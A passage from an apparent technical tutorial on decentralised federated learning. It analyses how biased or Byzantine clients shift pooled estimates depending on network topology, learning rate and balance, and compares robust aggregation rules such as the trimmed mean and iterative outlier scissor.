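$$\theta^*_{(d)} = \alpha b\sum_{r=0}^{\infty}(1-\alpha)^{d+10r} = \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)^d}{1-(1-\alpha)^{10}}\;b .$$

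The biased client itself has $d=0$, and the client that listens to it directly has $d=1$.

| Learning rate $\alpha$ | Biased client | Its direct listener | Most distant client | Mean of the nine normal clients | Mean of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $b$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.1b$ |
| 0.5 | $0.500b$ | $0.250b$ | $0.001b$ | $0.056b$ | $0.1b$ |
| 0.1 | $0.154b$ | $0.138b$ | $0.059b$ | $0.094b$ | $0.1b$ |
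| 0.01 | $0.105b$ | $0.104b$ | $0.096b$ | $0.099b$ | $0.1b$ |

The average over all ten clients is $0.1b$ in every row, which is also the pooled estimate. The ring is already perfectly balanced, with $\mathrm{SE}(W)=0$, so better balance cannot lower this average. A smaller learning rate brings the clients closer together, but they converge to $0.1b$ instead of 0. As the learning rate falls between the last two rows, the biased client's error drops from $0.154b$ to $0.105b$, while the normal clients' mean error rises slightly, from $0.094b$ to $0.099b$.

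A smaller learning rate delays the damage. If all ten clients start at the true parameter, their average error after $t$ rounds is $0.1b\,\{1-(1-\alpha)^t\}$, which reaches half its final size after 7 rounds at $\alpha=0.1$ and after 69 rounds at $\alpha=0.01$. Stopping early doesn't solve the problem, because clients that start from a wrong value lose that initial error at the same rate as they absorb the bias.

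### A star

In the equal-weight star, the hub has an influence weight of 1/2 and each of the nine leaves has one of 1/18. At the resting point, the hub's parameter $h$ and leaf $i$'s parameter $l_i$ satisfy

$$h=(1-\alpha)\,\frac19\sum_{i=1}^{9}l_i+\alpha c_{\text{hub}},\qquad l_i=(1-\alpha)\,h+\alpha c_i .$$

If the hub is biased, it is off by $h=b/(2-\alpha)$ and every leaf is off by $b(1-\alpha)/(2-\alpha)$. At $\alpha=0.1$ these errors are $0.526b$ and $0.474b$. If one leaf is biased instead, the other leaves are off by $b(1-\alpha)^2/\{9(2-\alpha)\}$, which is $0.047b$ at the same $\alpha$. A biased hub therefore shifts the leaves ten times as far as a biased leaf shifts the other leaves when $\alpha=0.1$.

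The star is badly unbalanced, with an $\mathrm{SE}(W)$ of 2.67, yet a biased leaf does only about half as much harm there as a biased client does on the ring. Influence weights always sum to one, so a biased client in a random position has an expected weight of 1/10 on any network of ten. Imbalance makes the weight vary between positions, so balance protects against the chance that the biased client is a hub. The root-mean-square shift of the influence-weighted average over the ten positions is $0.1b$ on the ring and $0.167b$ on the star.

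Doubly stochastic weights on the star, with 1/10 on every link, provide this protection without new links. With these weights, a biased hub shifts the leaves by $0.09b$ at $\alpha=0.1$, down from $0.474b$. The biased client's position still matters a little. A biased leaf shifts the other leaves by only $0.043b$, because its value reaches them through the hub and is down-weighted at each step. Both shifts approach $0.1b$ as $\alpha$ falls.

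### Pooling or learning alone

At $\alpha=1$ the factor $1-\alpha$ is zero, and the resting point is $c$. Each gradient step erases everything the client received from its neighbours, so every client learns alone. The normal clients are free of bias but have only their own data. As $\alpha$ approaches zero on a balanced network, the normal clients use everyone's data and take on the whole pooled bias.

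The better choice depends on the sampling noise. Suppose that each client has $n=100$ observations with variance 1. A normal client that learns alone has a mean squared error of $1/n$, which is 0.01. Full pooling over $M$ clients, one of them biased, has a mean squared error of

$$\Big(\frac bM\Big)^2+\frac1{Mn},$$

or $0.01b^2+0.001$ with ten clients. Pooling is better if

$$b<\sqrt{\frac{M(M-1)}{n}},$$

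and the right side is about 0.95 here. On the star with equal weights and a very small learning rate, the limit is about 0.17 if the hub is biased and 1.53 if a leaf is. A normal client deciding whether to join would need to know where the biased client sits as well as how biased it is.

A bias of 0.95 is 9.5 times the standard error of one client's local average, so the biased client would stand out clearly if anyone compared the ten averages. Smaller biases can still do harm. At $b=0.32$ the pooled bias equals the pooled estimate's sampling error, so the clients have already lost much of the benefit of having ten data sets. When $b$ is below about 0.105, keeping the biased client is better than excluding it. The nine normal clients alone give a variance of $1/900$, and the biased client's hundred observations lower the variance by more than they add in squared bias.

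The limit of 0.95 shrinks as clients collect more data. With 10,000 observations each it is only 0.095, because a client with that much data gains little from the others, while the bias does not average out. With 100 clients, one of them biased, and 100 observations each, the limit is almost 10. The limit is higher here because a smaller share of the clients is biased, and Wu, Wang and colleagues prove a general theorem in which the pooled bias is proportional to that share.

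A high learning rate can do slightly better than either learning alone or pooling fully. On the ring with $b=1$, the normal clients' mean squared error averages 0.0091 at $\alpha=0.9$, compared with 0.0100 if they learn alone and 0.0110 if they pool fully. At this rate, each client uses a little information from its nearest neighbours and almost none from distant ones. The benefit is uneven, because the client that listens directly to the biased one takes on nearly all of the bias.

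### Experiments on position in larger networks

The star network suggests that a biased client does the most harm in the most central position. Several groups have tested this on larger networks, where the clients train neural networks instead of a single number. Most of their abnormal clients are Byzantine and deliberately send bad models.

Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning Networks*, trained image classifiers on Fashion-MNIST, which has ten classes of clothing pictures. Their main experiments had 25 clients, five of them abnormal. The abnormal clients trained on distorted images, sent out the resulting models and ignored all incoming ones. The researchers compared three ways of placing these clients: at random, far apart, and in the positions with the highest eigenvector centrality, a score that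 is high for clients whose neighbours also have high scores.

In geometric networks, where clients have random locations and link to others nearby, abnormal clients did the least damage in central positions when all clients had similar data, unlike in the star network. The normal clients' final accuracy was 34.8% with abnormal clients in central positions, 22.3% with them in random positions and 19.6% with them spread out.

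In Erdős–Rényi networks, where every pair of clients has the same chance of a link, position made a difference of less than one percentage point. Most clients in such a network have similar numbers of neighbours and short paths to all the others. The gap between arrangements also narrowed to about one percentage point in geometric networks when each client had images from only three classes.

One of the paper's settings, a geometric network of ten clients with a single abnormal one, closely resembles the hand calculation. Accuracy suffered most when the abnormal client was in the central position. The accuracy lost, summed over all rounds, was about 20% higher for the central position than for the paper's spread-out method, which amounts to a random choice when there is only one client to place.

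In *Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to preferential attachment networks, in which new clients tend to link to those that already have many links, creating a few large hubs. In sparse networks of this kind, central positions did the most damage, with a final accuracy of 19.3% against 21.1% for random positions. Central positions did much less damage as the networks became denser. Random positions did the most damage at medium density and spread-out ones at high density. When links and clients failed at random during training, random positions again led to the lowest final accuracy at all but the lowest failure rates, perhaps because the failures changed which clients were important.

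In *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026) compared more network types, using 50 clients, five of them abnormal, and 30 rounds of training on handwritten digits. The abnormal clients added a fixed error to the models they sent. They were placed in the usual arrangements and also in positions with a high exposure score, which measures how much weight abnormal clients' messages carry at normal clients over the 30 rounds. The score uses sums of powers of $W$, much like the resting-point formula without the discount $(1-\alpha)^k$. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, averaged over five runs.

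| Network | Random | Most links | Highest eigenvector centrality | Spread out | High exposure score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of ten tightly linked groups | 18.2 | 18.4 | 14.3 | 20.9 | 21.2 |
| Geometric | 15.2 | 15.3 | 9.1 | 18.4 | 20.6 |
| Scale-free (a few large hubs) | 14.1 | 19.6 | 18.4 | 17.1 | 20.5 |
| Core and periphery | 13.1 | 19.3 | 18.8 | 17.1 | 20.8 |

Central positions did more damage than spread-out ones in networks with hubs or a core, and less in geometric networks and rings of groups. Some 95% confidence intervals are as wide as ±4.5 points, so small differences within a row mean little. For eigenvector centrality, the contrast between the two kinds of network is much larger than this uncertainty.

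Gabrielli and Tolomei also ran a version closer to data contamination, in which the abnormal clients trained like the others but a fifth of their images carried a small mark and a wrong label. In scale-free networks, normal clients' models gave the wrong label to 19.7% of marked images when the abnormal clients were placed at random, 34.3% when they were spread out and 49.6% when they were the clients with the most links. In geometric networks the rates were 32.3%, 35.6% and 29.3%. The results therefore depend on network type even when abnormal clients do not send manipulated models.

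Abnormal hubs can do even more damage when normal clients use robust aggregators. In *Impact of Network Topology on Byzantine Resilience in Decentralized Federated Learning*, Bhattacharya, Helo and Siegel (2024) trained 128 clients with two robust aggregation rules while the abnormal clients sent random numbers as their parameters. In scale-free networks without abnormal clients, accuracy was 95% with one rule and 97% with the other. It was about 87% when 30% of clients, in random positions, were abnormal. When the abnormal clients were the 25% with the most links, it fell to 5% and 15%, respectively.

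The positions of the abnormal clients can also change how well a defence appears to work. Gabrielli and Tolomei repeated an earlier evaluation of BALANCE, a rule under which a client ignores models too far from its own. Four of the 20 clients were abnormal. When these four were in the positions used in the original evaluation, normal clients mislabelled 39.2% of marked images on a random network and 16.0% on a ring. When the four were in the high-exposure positions, the rates were 99.8% and 82.4%.

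### Why the experiments need not contradict the calculation

The biased client in the hand calculation keeps averaging with its neighbour, which limits its effect, whereas the abnormal clients in the experiments by Piaseczny and colleagues never average with theirs. If the biased client on the ring also ignores its neighbour and stays at $b$, the client $d$ links away settles at $(1-\alpha)^d\,b$. The nine normal clients' mean error at $\alpha=0.1$ is then $0.613b$, compared with $0.094b$ when the biased client averages with its neighbour. At $\alpha=0.01$ it is $0.951b$.

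A biased client that ignores its neighbours' values has all of the long-run influence wherever it sits in the network, so its position matters less. On the star at $\alpha=0.1$, such a client shifts the leaves by $0.9b$ if it is the hub, and the other leaves by $0.321b$ if it is a leaf. The hub's shift is less than three times the leaf's, compared with ten times when the biased client averages with its neighbours, and the two shifts become equal as $\alpha$ approaches zero.

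Two non-listening clients cause more error when they are far apart. On the ring at $\alpha=0.1$, the eight normal clients' mean error is $0.641b$ if the two are adjacent and $0.774b$ if they are on opposite sides. Spacing makes almost no difference for two biased clients that do listen, where the corresponding errors are $0.187b$ and $0.189b$.

Overlap probably explains much of the result for geometric networks, where the most central clients tend to sit in the same dense area. They affect the same neighbours and leave distant clients almost untouched. A single abnormal client has no other to overlap with, and in the ten-client experiment the central position was the worst. Using accuracy as the measure adds to the effect. A classifier that guesses at random among ten equally common classes is right 10% of the time, so a second abnormal neighbour can do little further damage to a client already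 near that level. The hand calculation measures distance from the truth, which has no such limit.

Eigenvector centrality is also an imperfect measure of influence. In the ten-client star, the hub's eigenvector centrality is three times a leaf's, but its influence weight is nine times a leaf's. But the choice of score cannot be the whole explanation, because in the 2025 study's geometric networks, choosing the clients with the most links also did less damage than choosing at random.

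Piaseczny and colleagues offer their own theoretical explanation. They prove a lower bound on the damage, and choosing the most central clients need not maximise this bound. The proof assumes that links run both ways and that every client has the same number of neighbours. In a connected network of this kind, all clients have the same eigenvector centrality, so the bound cannot explain why central clients did less damage than others.

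The mixing matrices in Gabrielli and Tolomei's networks are doubly stochastic, so all 50 clients have the same influence weight and their positions should not matter in the long run. Thirty rounds are too few for this to take effect in a sparse network. Position also matters in the balanced star at $\alpha=0.1$, where a biased hub shifts the leaves about twice as far as a biased leaf does, even though all ten influence weights are equal. Influence weights describe where the network ends up after long training with a small learning rate. Before then, a normal client's error also depends on the number of links between it and the nearest abnormal client.

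## How a fraction of biased clients shifts the pooled estimate

In the ten-client example, one biased client shifted the pooled estimate of a mean by a tenth of its bias. Wu, Wang and colleagues prove a general version for any number of abnormal clients, models with many parameters and any smooth convex loss. If a fraction $\varrho$ of the clients is abnormal, the pooled estimate has a bias proportional to $\varrho$, and decentralised gradient descent brings every client close to that estimate.

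### Conditions

The proofs cover data contamination only, and they need conditions on the data, the loss and the network.

The observations must be independent, and each client's observations must come from a single distribution, which can differ between clients. The paper assumes that the gradient and curvature of the loss have bounded eighth moments, which limits how wildly they vary between observations. Each client's loss must be convex and must curve upwards in all directions at that client's best parameter. It may be flat elsewhere, which allows logistic regression, whose loss flattens out far from the minimum. The parameters must lie in a bounded region. Each abnormal client's gradient bias must be longer than some fixed minimum, which excludes clients whose data are only very slightly wrong.

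The network must satisfy

$$\big\|W^\top\big(I-\tfrac1M\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\big)W\big\|+\mathrm{SE}^2(W)\le\rho^2<1 .$$

The first term is the square of the largest possible ratio of the disagreement after a round of averaging to the size of the parameter list before it. The second term is the imbalance. For symmetric, doubly stochastic weights, the smallest possible $\rho$ is one minus the spectral gap, which is 2/3 for the balanced line of three hospitals.

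Unbalanced networks can meet this condition, as the line with equal weights does, with $\rho\approx0.55$. The equal-weight star of ten clients fails it because its $\mathrm{SE}^2(W)$ alone is 7.1. The directed circle in which each client receives from a single neighbour also fails it. Its imbalance is zero, but disagreement never shrinks, so the first term equals 1.

### The theorem

Let $\theta_{\text{pool}}$ be the parameter that minimises the expected loss over all clients, abnormal ones included. The pooled estimator $\hat\theta$ approaches it as each client collects more data. The mean squared error of $\hat\theta$ splits into two parts:

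$$\mathbb E\|\hat\theta-\theta_0\|^2=\underbrace{\mathbb E\|\hat\theta-\theta_{\text{pool}}\|^2}_{V}+\underbrace{\|\theta_{\text{pool}}-\theta_0\|^2+2(\theta_{\text{pool}}-\theta_0)^\top\mathbb E(\hat\theta-\theta_{\text{pool}})}_{B}.$$

$V$ is the variance due to sampling, and $B$ is the squared bias plus a small cross term. Write $\bar b$ for the average gradient bias of the abnormal clients. Theorem 1 of the paper establishes that $V$ is of order $1/N$ and that, apart from terms of smaller order,

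$$c_1\,\varrho^2\|\bar b\|^2\;\le\;B\;\le\;c_2\,\varrho^2\|\bar b\|^2$$

for positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. The theorem requires $\varrho$ to be small.

To see where the bias comes from, take the gradient of the expected pooled loss at $\theta_0$. Normal clients contribute nothing to it, so it equals $\varrho\bar b$. At $\theta_{\text{pool}}$ the same gradient is zero. The curvature between the two points has to account for the change, which gives

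$$\theta_{\text{pool}}-\theta_0=-\,\varrho\,\bar\Omega^{-1}\,\bar b ,$$

where $\bar\Omega$ is the average curvature of all clients' expected losses along the line from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_{\text{pool}}$. The shift is at most $\varrho\|\bar b\|$ divided by the smallest eigenvalue of $\bar\Omega$ and at least $\varrho\|\bar b\|$ divided by the largest. These eigenvalues determine $c_1$ and $c_2$. With the blood marker's curvature of 1 and $\bar b=-2$, the formula reproduces the shift of 0.02 for one faulty instrument among 100 hospitals.

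The cross term is small, of order $\varrho\|\bar b\|/N$, because the average of $\hat\theta$ differs from $\theta_{\text{pool}}$ by only about $1/N$. With at least one abnormal client, $\varrho$ is at least $1/M$, so the squared bias is larger than the cross term by a factor of order $n\|\bar b\|$ or more, unless the abnormal clients' biases nearly cancel.

$B$ does not depend on the network. Peng and colleagues obtain a similar result for classifiers trained on poisoned labels, where the learning error of plain averaging does not depend on which clients communicate with each other.

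### Why the lower bound matters

If a fixed share of the clients is abnormal and their average gradient bias is not zero, the mean squared error of the pooled estimator stays above a positive constant however much data the clients collect. An upper bound alone could not establish this damage. For the star network on sound data, for example, the upper bound is large, yet the estimate still improves as each client collects more observations.

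The bound also applies to every contaminated network that meets the conditions, not only to a worst case constructed by an adversary. If a few hospitals in a network use a miscalibrated instrument, the pooled estimate has a bias of this order even though no one intended it.

### Convergence to the wrong answer

The theorem concerns an estimator that no client can compute, since nobody holds all the data. Proposition 1 connects it to the algorithm. If $\alpha$ and $\mathrm{SE}(W)$ are small enough and the clients start close enough to the pooled estimator, then in the limit

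$$\Big(\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\|\theta_m^{\,\infty}-\hat\theta\|^2\Big)^{1/2}\;\lesssim\;\alpha+\mathrm{SE}(W),$$

where $\lesssim$ hides a constant that does not depend on the amount of data. The constant grows roughly like $1/(1-\rho)$ for networks that mix slowly. In the paper's simulations, 100 clients form a directed circle and each listens to the next 5 or the next 30. Here $\rho$ is about 0.996 for 5 neighbours and 0.86 for 30, so $1/(1-\rho)$ is about 250 in the sparse circle and 7 in the dense one.

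The lower bound also applies to the clients, whose root-mean-square distance from $\theta_0$ is at least $\|\hat\theta-\theta_0\|$ minus the error in Proposition 1. Once $\alpha+\mathrm{SE}(W)$ is well below the pooled bias, reducing that sum further cannot bring the clients closer to the truth. With a larger $\alpha$ or an unbalanced network, the clients can end up further from the pooled estimate, and sometimes closer to the truth, as the ten-client ring did at a learning rate of 0.9. So the theorem does not rule out a poorly tuned run doing better than a well-tuned one.

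The training process doesn't reveal the shift caused by biased clients, because the parameters still converge, the clients still reach consensus, and the gradient of the pooled loss still approaches zero.

### One hundred clients with flipped responses

Wu, Wang and colleagues simulate 100 clients with 100 observations each and 50 features, ten of which have coefficient 1. The noise has variance 1, and the best parameter for a client with flipped responses is $-\theta_0$. This setting is simple enough to calculate the pooled error directly, so the figures below come from the model rather than from the paper's simulation runs.

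All clients have the same expected curvature, so the pooled parameter is the plain average of their best parameters:

$$\theta_{\text{pool}}=(1-\varrho)\,\theta_0+\varrho\,(-\theta_0)=(1-2\varrho)\,\theta_0 .$$

The squared bias is $4\varrho^2\|\theta_0\|^2=40\varrho^2$. The ten coefficients that should be 1 come out at 0.98 on average with one flipped client and 0.6 with twenty. The other forty stay at 0.

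With sound data, the variance is about $p/N=50/10{,}000=0.005$. Flipped clients raise it as well. At a parameter a distance $d$ from a client's own best parameter, the gradient of a single observation has a total variance of $p+(p+1)d^2$. At $\theta_{\text{pool}}$, this distance is $2\varrho\|\theta_0\|$ for a normal client and $2(1-\varrho)\|\theta_0\|$ for a flipped one. Averaging over the clients gives

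$$V\approx\frac1N\Big\{p+4(p+1)\|\theta_0\|^2\,\varrho(1-\varrho)\Big\}.$$

The extra term arises because each client's sample of features is random. The flipped clients pull the estimate further in directions where their features happen to vary more than usual, and less far where they vary less.

| Flipped clients | Variance | Squared bias | Mean squared error | Oracle estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
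| 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.015 | 0.1 | 0.115 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.023 | 0.4 | 0.423 | 0.006 |
| 20 | 0.038 | 1.6 | 1.638 | 0.006 |

One flipped client holding 1% of the data more than doubles the mean squared error. The pooled estimate is then only as accurate as a regression on about 4,600 sound observations, though the network holds 10,000. The oracle estimator loses almost no accuracy.

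With twenty flipped clients, the pooled estimate is only as accurate as a regression on about 82 uncorrupted observations. A normal client that fits least squares to its own 100 observations has a mean squared error of $50/49$, or about 1.02, which is high because 100 observations are few for 50 coefficients. Joining the network improves a normal client's estimate with up to 15 flipped clients and worsens it with 16 or more.

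A normal client would struggle to detect a single flipped client. Using the pooled estimate instead of the true parameter raises the normal client's expected squared prediction error from 1 to about 1.01, but the average over 100 observations varies by about 0.14 by chance. With twenty flipped clients, the expected error rises to 2.6, which any client would detect if it knew the noise level or compared the result with its own model.

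In the paper's other two kinds of corruption, either only five features are relevant to the response, or the features are altered and the responses left unchanged. Both show how much the constants in the theorem matter. The figures for altered features rest on the assumption that each observation has its own random numbers between 0 and 1.

| Corruption | Length of gradient bias | Squared bias, 1 abnormal client | Squared bias, 20 abnormal clients |
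|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped responses | 6.3 | 0.004 | 1.6 |
| Five relevant features | 2.2 | 0.0005 | 0.2 |
| Altered features | 17.5 | 0.024 | 1.06 |

Altered features produce by far the largest gradient bias, but with twenty abnormal clients they do less damage than flipped responses. The random numbers in the altered features average 0.5, so raising all 50 coefficients together changes an abnormal client's predictions a great deal, and its loss curves 13 times as steeply in that direction as a normal client's. The pooled curvature $\bar\Omega$ therefore grows with the share of abnormal clients, and the same gradient bias shifts the estimate less. Increasing the number of abnormal clients from one to twenty multiplies the squared bias by 400 for the first two corruptions but only by about 43 for altered features.

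### When the bias is negligible

The bias does not affect the order of the error if its square is far below the variance. With a gradient bias of fixed size, this requires

$$\varrho^2\ll\frac1N .$$

If $k$ of the $M$ clients are abnormal, then $\varrho=k/M$ and $N=Mn$, so the condition becomes

$$M\gg n\,k^2 .$$

The number of clients must therefore be far larger than the number of observations per client times the square of the number of abnormal clients. In the regression with flipped responses, the squared bias $40k^2/M^2$ equals the clean variance $50/(nM)$ when $M=0.8\,nk^2$. With 100 observations per client and one flipped client, the two are equal at 80 clients, and the squared bias falls to a tenth of the variance at 800. With twenty flipped clients, these thresholds rise to 32,000 and 320,000.

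More data per client makes the condition harder to meet, because the bias does not average out. In a network of 8,000 clients with 10,000 observations each, a single flipped client contributes squared bias equal to the clean variance.

Hospital networks have difficulty meeting this condition because they have few clients with many records each. Fifty hospitals with 2,000 patients each fall far short of it even if only one is abnormal. A network of 100,000 phones with 20 records each meets it comfortably with twenty abnormal phones, since $nk^2$ is then 8,000, well below the number of phones. But the number of abnormal phones probably grows with the network. If 1% are abnormal, $k$ is 1,000 and $nk^2$ is 20 million.

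If the share of abnormal clients stays constant, adding clients reduces the variance as $1/M$ but leaves the squared bias unchanged, so the bias accounts for a growing part of the error. With 1% of clients flipped in the regression above, the mean squared error cannot fall below 0.004, a level that 12,500 uncorrupted observations alone would reach.

### Tighter conditions on learning rate and balance

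Abnormal clients also make it harder for the network to reach the pooled estimator. The bound that Wu, Huang and Wang prove for sound data is $\mathrm{SE}(W)+\alpha$ times the root-mean-square length of the clients' gradients at the true parameter. If all clients are normal, these gradients consist only of sampling noise and are of order $1/\sqrt n$. If a fraction $\varrho$ has gradient biases of typical length $b$, then

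$$\Big(\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\|\nabla L_m(\theta_0)\|^2\Big)^{1/2}\approx\Big(\frac{C}{n}+\varrho\,b^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

for some constant $C$. Once $n$ is large, this is about $\sqrt\varrho\,b$ and no longer shrinks with more data. Strictly, the gradients should be measured at $\theta_{\text{pool}}$, which the clients now approach. This turns $\sqrt\varrho$ into roughly $\sqrt{\varrho(1-\varrho)}$, which is of the same order.

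In the regression, the root-mean-square gradient is about 0.71 with sound data, 1.05 with one flipped client and 3.5 with twenty. With 10,000 observations per client, it drops to 0.07 with sound data, but one flipped client raises it to 0.64.

To match the pooled estimator's accuracy, the product of this factor and $\alpha+\mathrm{SE}(W)$ has to be $o(1/\sqrt N)$. The noise part leads to the familiar condition that $\alpha+\mathrm{SE}(W)$ be $o(1/\sqrt M)$. The bias part requires

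$$\alpha+\mathrm{SE}(W)=o\!\left(\frac1{\sqrt{\varrho N}}\right)=o\!\left(\frac1{\sqrt{kn}}\right),$$

where $kn$ is the number of corrupted observations. With 100 clients of 100 observations, the noise part requires values well below 0.1. One abnormal client leads to the same figure, and twenty lower it to about 0.022, before allowing for the size of $b$. If a fixed share of clients is abnormal, the condition has the same order as $o(1/\sqrt N)$.

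The fraction enters as $\sqrt\varrho$ here, although the pooled bias is proportional to $\varrho$, because the bound has to cover the case in which the abnormal clients are also the most influential ones. Suppose the clients estimate a mean with a very small learning rate. They then settle at an average with influence weights $\pi_m$, and the distance from the pooled estimate is

$$\Big|\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big(\pi_m-\frac1M\Big)b_m\Big|\;\le\;s\,\sqrt\varrho\,b,$$

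where $s$ is the standard deviation of $M\pi_m$ over the clients, and the inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. In the equal-weight star of ten clients, $s$ is 1.33, so with one biased client the right side is $0.42b$. If that client is the hub, the actual distance is $0.4b$, which nearly reaches the bound. If it is a leaf, the distance is only $0.044b$.

The tighter condition matters only if something else removes the bias from the pooled estimate. It is stricter than the condition for sound data when $kn$ exceeds $M$. In that case $nk^2$ also exceeds $M$, so the pooled estimate has a bias at least about as large as its sampling error, and getting closer to it would be of little use. But a defence that corrects the bias while corrupted clients still take gradient steps may need the smaller learning rate and the better balance to benefit fully from the correction.

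### Larger fractions

The formula $\theta_{\text{pool}}=(1-2\varrho)\theta_0$ holds for any fraction $\varrho$ of flipped clients, because squared-error losses have the same curvature everywhere. At $\varrho=1/2$ the flipped clients cancel the normal ones and the pooled coefficients are all zero. Above $1/2$, the pooled coefficients have the opposite signs to those in $\theta_0$. Wu, Wang and colleagues assume throughout that fewer than half of the clients are abnormal.

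For other losses, the proportionality to $\varrho$ is accurate only while $\varrho$ is small. Take a logistic regression with one feature that is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, a true coefficient of 2, and abnormal clients with flipped labels. The pooled coefficient satisfies

$$\tanh(\theta_{\text{pool}}/2)=(1-2\varrho)\tanh(\theta_0/2).$$

With 1% of clients flipped, the pooled estimate is 1.93, very close to a linear extrapolation from the gradient bias and curvature at $\theta_0$. With 20% flipped, the estimate is 0.99, whereas the extrapolation gives 0.55. The logistic loss has greater curvature nearer zero, so the shift grows more slowly as the estimate approaches zero.

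The proof needs a small $\varrho$ because the conditions guarantee upward curvature only at each client's own best parameter and, by continuity, close to it. If the abnormal clients pulled $\theta_{\text{pool}}$ far from $\theta_0$, the normal clients' losses could be almost flat there and do little to limit the shift. A small fraction of abnormal clients keeps $\theta_{\text{pool}}$ close enough to $\theta_0$ for the normal clients' curvature to limit the shift.

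### Biases that cancel

The theorem's bias term contains the average gradient bias $\bar b$, so errors in opposite directions can offset each other. If one hospital's instrument reads 2 units too high and another's reads 2 units too low, $\bar b$ is zero and the pooled estimate is unbiased. The lower bound is then also zero, even though both hospitals' biases are large enough to meet the condition for abnormal clients.

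Client biases leave the pooled estimate unchanged only if the clients' gradients cancel at the true parameter. It is not enough for the parameters that the clients would reach on their own to average to the truth. Suppose two clients have quadratic losses with curvatures 4 and 1, and their best parameters are one unit above and one unit below the truth, respectively. Their gradient biases are $-4$ and $1$, so the pooled estimate moves towards the first client's best parameter.

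The biases are unlikely to cancel completely by chance. If $k$ abnormal clients have biases of equal length in independent random directions, the squared length of their average bias is about $1/k$ of what it would be if they all pointed the same way. For twenty abnormal clients with biases as long as those of the flipped clients, this reduces the squared bias in the regression from 1.6 to about 0.08, which is still 16 times the clean variance. The condition for a negligible bias relaxes from $M\gg nk^2$ to $M\gg nk$. Shared causes, such as the same faulty software or a coordinated attack, make the biases point the same way, as flipped responses do here.

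Individual clients can be wrong even when the biases cancel in the pooled estimate. Suppose two biased clients sit on opposite sides of the directed ring of ten, one with bias $b$ and the other with $-b$. At $\alpha=0.1$, the eight normal clients are off by between $0.041b$ and $0.057b$, upwards if the nearest biased client upstream is the positive one and downwards otherwise. At $\alpha=0.01$, their errors shrink to about $0.005b$. This is the only kind of bias that a smaller learning rate reduces, because the clients' average is already right and they only need to agree on it.

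## Replacing the neighbour average with an outlier-resistant rule

Replacing the plain neighbour average with a robust aggregator can limit the damage from abnormal clients. Researchers developed most robust aggregators for networks with a central server, which collects every client's message and sends the same result to all of them. Wu, Chen and Ling found two failures that arise only without a server, when each client applies such a rule to its own neighbours' messages. They designed a rule, *iterative outlier scissor* (IOS), to avoid both.

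In their setting, clients take the gradient step before they aggregate, and the abnormal clients are Byzantine.

### The median, the trimmed mean and IOS

To compute the *coordinate-wise median*, the client takes the middle value among its own and its neighbours' values for each entry of the parameter vector, or the mean of the middle two if the number of values is even.

The *trimmed mean* also works entry by entry. *BRIDGE* (Fang, Yang and Bajwa, 2019) uses it in a method called Byzantine-resilient decentralised gradient descent. Each client sorts its neighbours' values, discards the $b$ largest and the $b$ smallest, and averages the rest with its own value. It then takes a gradient step, using the gradient at its own parameter from before the averaging. Here $b$ is an upper limit on the number of Byzantine clients in the network, and each client needs at least $2b+1$ neighbours.

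IOS works with whole parameter vectors instead of single entries. It starts from a symmetric, doubly stochastic mixing matrix for the full network, Byzantine clients included. The Metropolis–Hastings rule is one way to build such a matrix. If the two clients on a link have $d_1$ and $d_2$ neighbours, the link gets the smaller of $1/(d_1+1)$ and $1/(d_2+1)$, and each client keeps its remaining weight for itself. In every round, client $m$ then does the following:

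1. It computes the weighted average of its own message and all its neighbours' messages.
2. It discards the neighbour's message that lies furthest from this average. It never discards its own.
3. It repeats both steps with the remaining messages until it has discarded $q_m$ of them, where $q_m$ is its estimate of how many of its neighbours are Byzantine.
4. It outputs the weighted average of what remains, with the weights rescaled to sum to one.

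Suppose a client's own value is 4, its four normal neighbours send 1, 3, 5 and 7, and a Byzantine neighbour sends 20. The five normal values average 4, while all six average 6.67. The median of the six is 4.5. With $b=1$, the trimmed mean discards 1 and 20 and averages 3, 5 and 7 with the client's own 4, which gives 4.75. With equal weights and $q=1$, IOS compares each neighbour's value with 6.67. It discards 20, the furthest away, and averages the rest, which gives 4.

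A Byzantine client can also send a less conspicuous value, such as 8.

| Rule | Byzantine neighbour sends 20 | Byzantine neighbour sends 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 6.67 | 4.67 |
| Median | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Trimmed mean, $b=1$ | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| IOS, $q=1$ | 4 | 5.4 |
| Average of the normal values | 4 | 4 |

When the neighbour sends 8, the average of all six values is 4.67. The normal value 1 is 3.67 from this average and the 8 is only 3.33 from it, so IOS discards the 1, keeps the 8, and gives a worse result than the plain average. In this neighbourhood, the most harmful high value is just under 8.5, which raises the IOS result to almost 5.5. The trimmed mean stays at or below 4.75 however large the neighbour's value is.

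IOS always outputs a weighted average of complete messages, which is an advantage over coordinate-wise rules when parameters are long vectors. A coordinate-wise rule can combine entries from different neighbours into a vector that resembles none of them. For example, the coordinate-wise median of $(1,1,0)$, $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$ is $(1,1,1)$, which is not a weighted average of the three vectors because the entries of any such average sum to 2.

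### Comparing a rule with an honest average

If a client knew which neighbours were Byzantine, it could average the others. Wu, Chen and Ling judge a rule by how closely its output matches such an average. Let $\bar\theta_m=\sum_k w_{mk}\theta_k$ be a weighted average over client $m$ and its normal neighbours only. The weights form the *virtual mixing matrix* $W$, with one row and one column per normal client and rows that sum to one. It is virtual because no client ever uses these weights directly. The *contraction constant* $\rho_{\text{agg}}$ is a number for which

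$$\|\text{output of the rule at client } m-\bar\theta_m\|\;\le\;\rho_{\text{agg}}\,\max_k\|\theta_k-\bar\theta_m\|$$

holds at every normal client, where $k$ runs over client $m$ itself and its normal neighbours. A constant of zero means that the rule reproduces the honest average exactly. The plain average has no finite constant, because a Byzantine neighbour can move it any distance.

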